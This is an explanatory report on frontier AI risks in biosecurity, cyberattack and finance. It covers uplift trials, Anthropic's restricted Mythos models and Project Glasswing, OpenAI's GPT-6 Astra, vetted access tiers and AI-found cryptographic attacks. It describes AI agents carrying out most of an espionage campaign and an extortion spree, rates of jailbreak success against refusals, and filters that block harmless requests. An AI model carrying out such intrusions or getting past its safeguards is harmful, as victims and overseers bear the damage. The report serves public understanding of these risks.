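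AI can help novices more with planning than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions a 2026 study in which, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That ratio is well above the upper end of the interval for laboratory work, although the models and tasks also differed.

### Why developers raised their safeguards anyway

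Anthropic had acted before the Active Site trial began. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help to people with a basic technical background. Part of its evidence was a planning trial, listed by Gupta and colleagues, in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. In July OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for its user, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary. Google also tightened its safeguards that year.

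The trial in which novices got so little help used several of these companies' models, including the Claude Opus 4 series. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed that AI helped, whereas the companies had asked whether they could safely assume that it didn't. When the evidence is weak, the answer to both questions can be no, so the trial's result doesn't necessarily mean that the companies raised a false alarm.

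The trial's interval includes 2, so the result does not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chance of success. A company that had decided in advance that a doubling would justify filters could not have used the result to remove them. The trial also measured the average novice after eight weeks, while the company has to consider the most persistent and talented of millions of users, who may have much longer.

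Precaution can't justify keeping strict filters regardless of the evidence, because the filters have drawbacks. Anthropic admitted in June 2026 that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. A large trial with current models could justify relaxing such safeguards if the whole interval for its estimate of uplift lay below the level the company considers dangerous. The 2025 trial can't justify relaxing them for models released a year later.

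### The judgement on Mythos 5

The harder decisions in 2026 concern experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare specialists needed for a new weapon, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

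These statements are consistent, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the rare expert who knows how to lead the work. A well-funded group might finish its reading, planning and data analysis in half the time and still be unable to proceed without that person. Outsiders can't easily check how close the model is to filling that role. Anthropic judged its own product, and no published laboratory trial comparable to Active Site's has tested trained people on such work.

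Anthropic added biology filters to Fable 5, the version for general use, and gave Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted, only to a few trusted partners.

Later decisions followed the same pattern. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up experts. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, again "with some uncertainty".

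### Many novices, a few experts or states

People who worry most about novices point to how many people could use AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* contrasts this with the view of David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, that most people don't want to commit terrorism and that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. The two could agree about the present, but Amodei argues that AI would make up for the missing expertise, leaving only the rarity of the motive as protection.

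The case for putting experts first is that they can use what today's models already offer. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a precise question, while a novice often can't do either. In an experiment by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 proposed changes that made a routine laboratory method 79 times as efficient. The work was harmless, and it is evidence about the efficiency of one method, not about weapons. But competent people carried out the model's suggestions and reported the results, which the Active Site novices could seldom do.

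The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, in which letters containing anthrax killed five people, offer some support for this view. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If that is correct, he had the training, the material and the workplace, and already had everything that AI provides. However, experts like him are rare, and one case is little evidence of how many other experts would want to carry out an attack.

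States with weapons programmes can overcome every barrier in the table if they spend enough. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. A state today could train its own model, or run a downloaded one without its developer's filters, so refusals in a public chatbot would hardly affect it. Governments have a strong reason not to attack, because they fear retaliation and a disease that spreads back across the border, but their programmes can still cause deaths by accident. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. AI that let states do more of this work could make such accidents more likely.

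According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialist forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. If the risk from novices rises in proportion to their uplift and all other risk stays the same, novices would account for a quarter of the risk before the uplift, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for instance by treating high novice uplift as a sign that experts would also gain. Either way, they expected risk to grow more slowly than novices' laboratory skill.

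On present evidence, trained people and well-funded groups seem to be the more immediate danger, because a model can speed up skilled people's work without giving novices the hands-on experience they lack. That conclusion depends heavily on developers' own judgements, and Sella Nevo of RAND says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows which actor will try to exploit AI's biological capabilities first. There is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

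The right protection depends on whether the threat comes from novices, experts or states. Filters on public chatbots mainly obstruct novices. An expert with a plausible reason to ask may get through the same filters or qualify for vetted access, so companies would have to check users and monitor their activity. Against states, the most useful thing a developer can do is protect its model weights.

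### Skill and intent as limits

Sceptics reply that all of this overstates how much information helps. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that AI can speed up research and planning, but says that most later steps are physical and that all of them have to succeed. If seven steps each had a 50% chance of working, all seven would work less than 1% of the time.

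The arithmetic is correct for someone who gets one try at each step. If he gets three tries at each step, and each try has an independent 50% chance of success, he completes a given step 87.5% of the time and all seven about 39% of the time. He would need enough time and material, and would have to notice when a step had failed. A model that is good at troubleshooting might help most with noticing failures. But a novice who keeps making the same mistake doesn't get three independent tries, and the Active Site participants had unlimited attempts and still mostly failed.

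SecureBio's scientists disagree about how hard the skills are to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that a person can learn the basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that the expert judgement needed to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. Olvera thinks that even basic techniques depend on a feel that comes with long practice.

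In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells growing within eight weeks and without a teacher, which surprised the researchers and supports SecureBio's position. Only about one in fifteen of them finished the core sequence, which supports Olvera's. The disagreement is therefore about which skills an attack would require, and people who know the answer in detail have good reasons not to publish it.

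Sceptics also see terrorists' intent as a limit on the risk. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's counterterrorism centre, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical and biological ones. That is sensible advice for preventing the most likely attacks, but it is less persuasive for preventing the deadliest ones, because some pathogens, unlike bombs, can spread from person to person.

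Terrorists' past choice of other weapons is also a less reliable guide to their future choices than it seems. They may have avoided biological weapons because these were expensive and unreliable. If AI made them cheaper and more reliable, the same preferences could lead some terrorists to pursue them.

In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to make such expectations testable in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out the likely causes. The paper examines how a major cyber, biological or chemical attack might come about, and how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

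This approach shifts some attention from the attacker to the people who train, release and regulate models. A developer can't do much about an attacker's motives, but it can decide whether to test a model before release and who may use it without filters. Writing predictions down beforehand also makes it harder for people to claim after an attack that it confirmed what they had always believed. But nobody can fully score the predictions until an attack happens, and a single attack by a novice wouldn't prove that novices had been the greatest danger.

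## Cyberattack, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack takes place in software, so an AI agent with network access can carry out many of the steps itself. Cybersecurity is also the clearest example of a dual-use field, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for the same flaws.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. Defenders write exploits too, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is. A defender then reports the flaw so that the makers can publish a patch, which is a corrected version of the software, while an attacker tries to use the exploit before users install the patch.

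AI that is better at finding software flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who is faster. Suppose attackers need 10 days to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders need 30 days to find it, write a patch and get users to install it. Users are then vulnerable for 20 days. If AI halves both times, the vulnerable period falls to 10 days, but if it halves only the attackers' time, the period rises to 25.

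AI may well help attackers more at first, because it does little to speed up some of the defenders' work. People have to check reports and test patches, and a hospital can't always restart its machines the same day to install them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck in security is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. In the longer term defenders have an advantage, since they can scan a program before they release it, and a patch that everyone installs stops all attackers from using the flaw it fixes.

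### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

These are Anthropic's own figures, but the company described some flaws that the software's makers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.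 For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint of the details, so that it can later prove what it had found without helping attackers now.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to use the model first.

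Eleven launch partners received access: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said its first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

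### The British tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Mythos Preview independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

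AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 in an earlier test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

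Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. Small differences in reliability also have a larger effect over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish the attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish it 60% of the time.

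The same arithmetic shows why defenders matter. The simulated networks had no active defenders and few intrusion-detection tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. If a real security team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, the intruder would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. The 5% is invented, and a test without defenders can't measure the real figure.

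The model also started the tests with access to the network, so they did not measure its ability to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was unknown.

AISI's other tests, which pose shorter, separate problems, are becoming too easy. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests can't measure how long a task it can complete.

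### Was the alarm overstated?

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding flaws from that of writing exploits. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because some comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an early version of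 Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in use of the model, and older models might have found many of these flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a start-up, says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This result means less if the models were told where to look, since most of the work of finding flaws in a large program is deciding which lines to check.

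In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools he had used before. Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

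A company can exaggerate a danger for publicity and still be largely right about it. AISI thought Mythos Preview's skills came from general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, the model is less exceptional, but other developers are more likely to produce the same skills without aiming for them. Software developer Simon Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) backed the restriction at the time. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

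### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. In August, the company put GPT-6 Astra under stricter controls as a precaution, and on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI judged that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

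Most of the evidence on Astra comes from OpenAI itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, it also found and used two zero-days. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system starting from an ordinary user's account.

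Irregular, an outside testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This fits poorly with OpenAI's definition of Critical, which refers to "hardened" systems. The two companies may have used the word differently, and the experts in OpenAI's trials may have achieved more with the model. Irregular still thought attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

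OpenAI planned a general release with safeguards that would block ordinary users from the most advanced cyber work. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a nearly 60% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, so OpenAI also relies on filters outside the model and on monitoring accounts.

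On November 5, OpenAI released a more specialised version. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers got it at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. Those customers belonged to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised offensive work such as simulated attacks, which is separate from Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders.

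OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the company also says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The newspaper warns that independent verification is limited. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites TechCrunch as describing patches for 948 "potential issues" rather than working exploits.

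Google made a similar choice on September 30, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Who decides, and for whom

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to restrict a model, but the thresholds don't specify which customers should have it. The Next Web made this point about OpenAI's framework in August. Companies address this through vetted access, and so far they mostly choose the customers themselves.

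In October 2026, Anthropic divided its approved users into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
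| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID to apply. A company that wants Red Team access must show evidence such as professional certificates, a public record of finding flaws or a redacted test report. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

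Companies have a financial interest in who gets access to these models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets the model can sell services that a rival without it can't match. Restricting access also lets the developers earn money from a model they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer refused access for safety reasons, though none of this shows that developers choose badly.

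Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the American government, so a Bolivian grid operator that needed this tier would depend on a foreign company and a foreign government. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators need only the Defense tier. But even for that tier, according to an October version of its programme rules, it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to share its access. Those concerns are reasonable for a state-controlled firm in a hostile country, but they could also exclude an ordinary hospital there. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

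Small defenders face practical obstacles. From December 15, 2026, users in the Defense tier must have logins that resist phishing and must stop using long-lived access keys. These are sensible rules, but a hospital with two IT staff may not get round to following them. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can apply, but if the model sends her 200 reports, she will have no more time than before to fix the problems. Funding may help a little. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August to give open-source developers free use, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with few resources.

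People can also benefit without using the model. Everyone who installs an update to Linux or Firefox gets the fixes, and a hospital can hire an approved security firm that uses the model and gives it the finished report. But perhaps nobody has examined the hospital's own old or unusual software. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

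Toh and Jain would take the choice away from developers. They propose three tiers of access: anyone could use deliberately limited systems anonymously for learning, registered users could use stronger ones for research and business, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. National AI safety institutes would apply the criteria, and an international standards body would publish them.

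An outside body would have no product to sell, but a national institute might favour its own country's defenders. The proposal also classifies whole systems, whereas the companies restrict particular functions. Anthropic's Fable 5 answers ordinary questions itself and passes some risky cyber and biology requests to a weaker model. Read strictly, Toh and Jain's rule would put Fable 5 in the top tier because of its underlying skill, and an accountant could no longer use it to write a report. Restricting functions preserves more of the benefit, but only while the filters work.

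### Compromised accounts and the length of the head start

Vetting confirms who a customer is, but can't guarantee that only that person will use the account. Suppose 200 organisations each have 25 approved users, and each user's account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over by a criminal in a year. Criminals would then take over five accounts a year on average. An approved user could also turn to crime, and a background check might not reveal it.

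Developers try to limit what someone with a stolen account can do. By default, OpenAI lets other software send requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, and it requires a physical security key for individual Daybreak accounts. Anthropic generally keeps records of how customers use Mythos so that it can look for misuse. A developer that detects a stolen account can shut it off, but any exploit the thief has already copied will work until users install a patch. The Verge Today mentions that at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos within about a month of its announcement. This is thin evidence, but unauthorised access is a predictable failure.

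Defenders' head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. GPT-5.5 had already completed The Last Ones by May. Defenders can lose their lead as soon as someone offers a model with similar skills and no filters, and in AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models trailed the frontier by only 6 to 10 months.

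Once attackers have such a model, keeping a similar one from defenders does more harm than good. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloaded models with the safeguards removed. Vetted access is therefore most useful for gaining time to patch. Patches that are still uninstalled when attackers get a similar model will have protected no one by then, and may even help attackers find the vulnerabilities.

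### Which attackers gain most

The best-documented case of a state using AI in a cyberattack is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work against government agencies, technology companies and other valuable targets, finding security flaws, moving through networks and extracting data with little human supervision.

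That percentage measures labour saved, not uplift. A state with many trained hackers might have run the same campaign without AI. But if people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The figure comes from the developer of the model the group used.

In a 2025 case that Jackson and colleagues also take from Anthropic, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations in a month. The agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. He probably couldn't have done this without the agent, so AI may have helped him more than it helped the state, although a state's targets matter more to national security.

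Both cases predate Mythos Preview. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no comparably detailed public account of a criminal attack using a model of its class. OpenAI says it is seeing more attempts to use its models to cause harm, but that alone doesn't show how many succeed or who is behind them. The lack of a public case could mean that filters are working, that victims don't know how they were attacked, or that older tools still work well enough for criminals.

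Being able to find software flaws cheaply may help criminal groups more than rich states, which could already pay specialists to find them. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. If unfiltered models become equally good, a criminal group could afford to find many such flaws. Criminals don't need new flaws, though, because so many organisations leave old ones unpatched. The victims would often be hospitals, schools and small companies, whose networks most resemble the weakly defended ones in AISI's tests.

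As with biology, safeguards obstruct an unskilled criminal more than a state. A criminal who can't pass an identity check has no easy way to get the model's help once the public version refuses his requests. A state could steal an approved user's login or place an agent inside an approved company.

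## The financial system and the warning to American banks

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to defend their systems.

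Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, acknowledged the meeting on Fox News on April 10 and said there was "definitely a sense of urgency". Most of the details come from anonymous sources. They told Bloomberg that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were invited, and that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Reuters found two sources of its own, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the Treasury did not immediately respond.

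Most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, so the short notice is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems. Powell's presence is stronger evidence, and some of Bloomberg's sources took it as a sign that officials feared for the financial system as a whole. Anthropic had not published any example of Mythos attacking a bank. The closest example was a browser flaw that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

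### What regulators did next

The Treasury asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. Three days after the Washington meeting, the Bank of Canada discussed the model with Canada's major banks, and the Bank of England planned similar talks. In July the European Central Bank told large banks to draw up action plans, repair flaws faster and replace outdated systems, according to BNT News' *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published reports on AI that summer.

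The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identified most of the dangers before Mythos. Its November 2024 report listed cyberattacks, dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together and poorly understood models. In October 2025 the Board found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms used AI.

Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, sharply criticized the American response in a letter to Bessent on June 3 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that he had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for the model, while his department continued to loosen bank supervision. She pointed to fewer bank examiners and to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which had lost almost a third of its staff in 2025.

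She also objected to a proposed rule that would let examiners act on a weakness only if material harm to a bank's finances was "likely", rather than just possible. If 20 banks each had a flaw with a 5% chance of ruining the bank within a year, no single failure would be likely, but on average one of the banks would fail that year.

Warren's letter gives no example of a bank that suffered because of the cuts, and the proposed rule does recognize that cybersecurity deficiencies can be unsafe. When she charged that Bessent had merely held a meeting, she also left out the previous day's executive order, which directed agencies to help community banks obtain security tools. Her objection to the rule is stronger, because examiners can't easily estimate how likely an attack is through a flaw that nobody has found yet.

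### Four ways AI could harm finance

A cyberattack is only one of the ways AI could damage the financial system, and some of the others require no attacker.

| Route | Capability | Who directs it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from outside | Finding and exploiting software flaws, or breaking encryption | Criminals, a state or an AI agent | A way into a bank, a payment network or one of their suppliers |
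| Shared errors | Advice good enough for many firms to rely on | Nobody; the firms mean no harm | Influence over lending, pricing or investment at many firms |
| Harmful trading | Fast trading, or learning which trades pay | Trading firms, a manipulator or the trading system itself | Permission to place live orders |
| An agent with money | Planning over long periods and dealing with people and software | The agent's owner or the agent itself | Bank accounts, digital wallets or payment credentials |

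The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows that an outside attacker can steal through a payment network without breaking the network itself, by sending orders that look genuine. Hackers, whom American authorities later linked to North Korea, got into the bank's computers and sent 35 orders to move nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank carried out five, for a total of $101 million, and stopped the rest.

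Warren's letter cites a 2025 Federal Reserve study that found nearly all major American financial institutions rely on many of the same critical services from cloud providers and cybersecurity firms. A model that finds a flaw in one of those services could give an attacker a way into dozens of banks.

### What lay behind the encryption warnings

Banks use public-key cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. RSA, a common method, is based on the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can work out those primes can read the messages or forge the sender's signature. Working out the primes for the 2,048-bit version used in online banking would take many trillions of years, according to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. But a powerful enough quantum computer could break today's public-key methods in hours, according to The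 Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026). NIST has therefore published post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist both conventional and quantum computers.

In early November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Those keys are outdated, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Later that month, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

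On November 30, Anthropic made a narrower announcement, that its unreleased models had found a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the structured kind has extra patterns that make encryption more efficient. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The same research increased Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra patterns.

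CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, explains why an attack can be important in theory but useless in practice. The number of operations the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as the structured parts of the lattice get bigger, but at the sizes in use it is vastly slower than older attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few for it to break the smallest version of either standard.

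Two invented formulas show how both can be true. Suppose an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1,280, so the new one is far slower. At n = 16,384, the old attack takes 2^8,192 steps and the new one takes 2^3,920, so the new one is far faster, though still impossible to run in practice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack, but nobody knows whether the improvements will threaten real keys.

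On December 2, three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The statement did not identify the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research, and that the NSA's new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The next day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It still urged organisations to adopt them faster, because the older methods are easier for a quantum computer to break.

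British regulators were more worried about banks. Seers's *UK watchdog urges banks to prepare for AI-driven cryptography risks* reports that Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, told Parliament that frontier AI, as well as quantum computing, now seemed to pose a decryption risk. The chief executive of Lloyds Bank saw no immediate security concern. The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that the central bank told lenders on December 2 to upgrade faster.

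For payments, forged signatures would probably be worse than lost secrecy. A thief who decrypted last year's card payments would get private information and card numbers, many of them expired, while one who could forge a bank's signature could send false payment orders or a fake software update. A quantum attack would require a machine that only a state or a very large company could build, but software using a mathematical shortcut on ordinary computers could be copied, so criminals might get it too.

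None of the confirmed findings gives anyone that ability against the encryption banks are supposed to be using, but replacing it will be slow. PYMNTS's *Frontier AI Finds Cracks in the Math Behind Bank Security* points out that banks have encryption in payment systems, cash machines, mobile apps and old central computers, and don't always know where. BNT News reports that only 8% of 85 EU banks surveyed had a plan for replacing their encryption. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a gradual transition would cost banks worldwide about $12 billion, and a rushed one up to $25 billion.

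### One model at many firms

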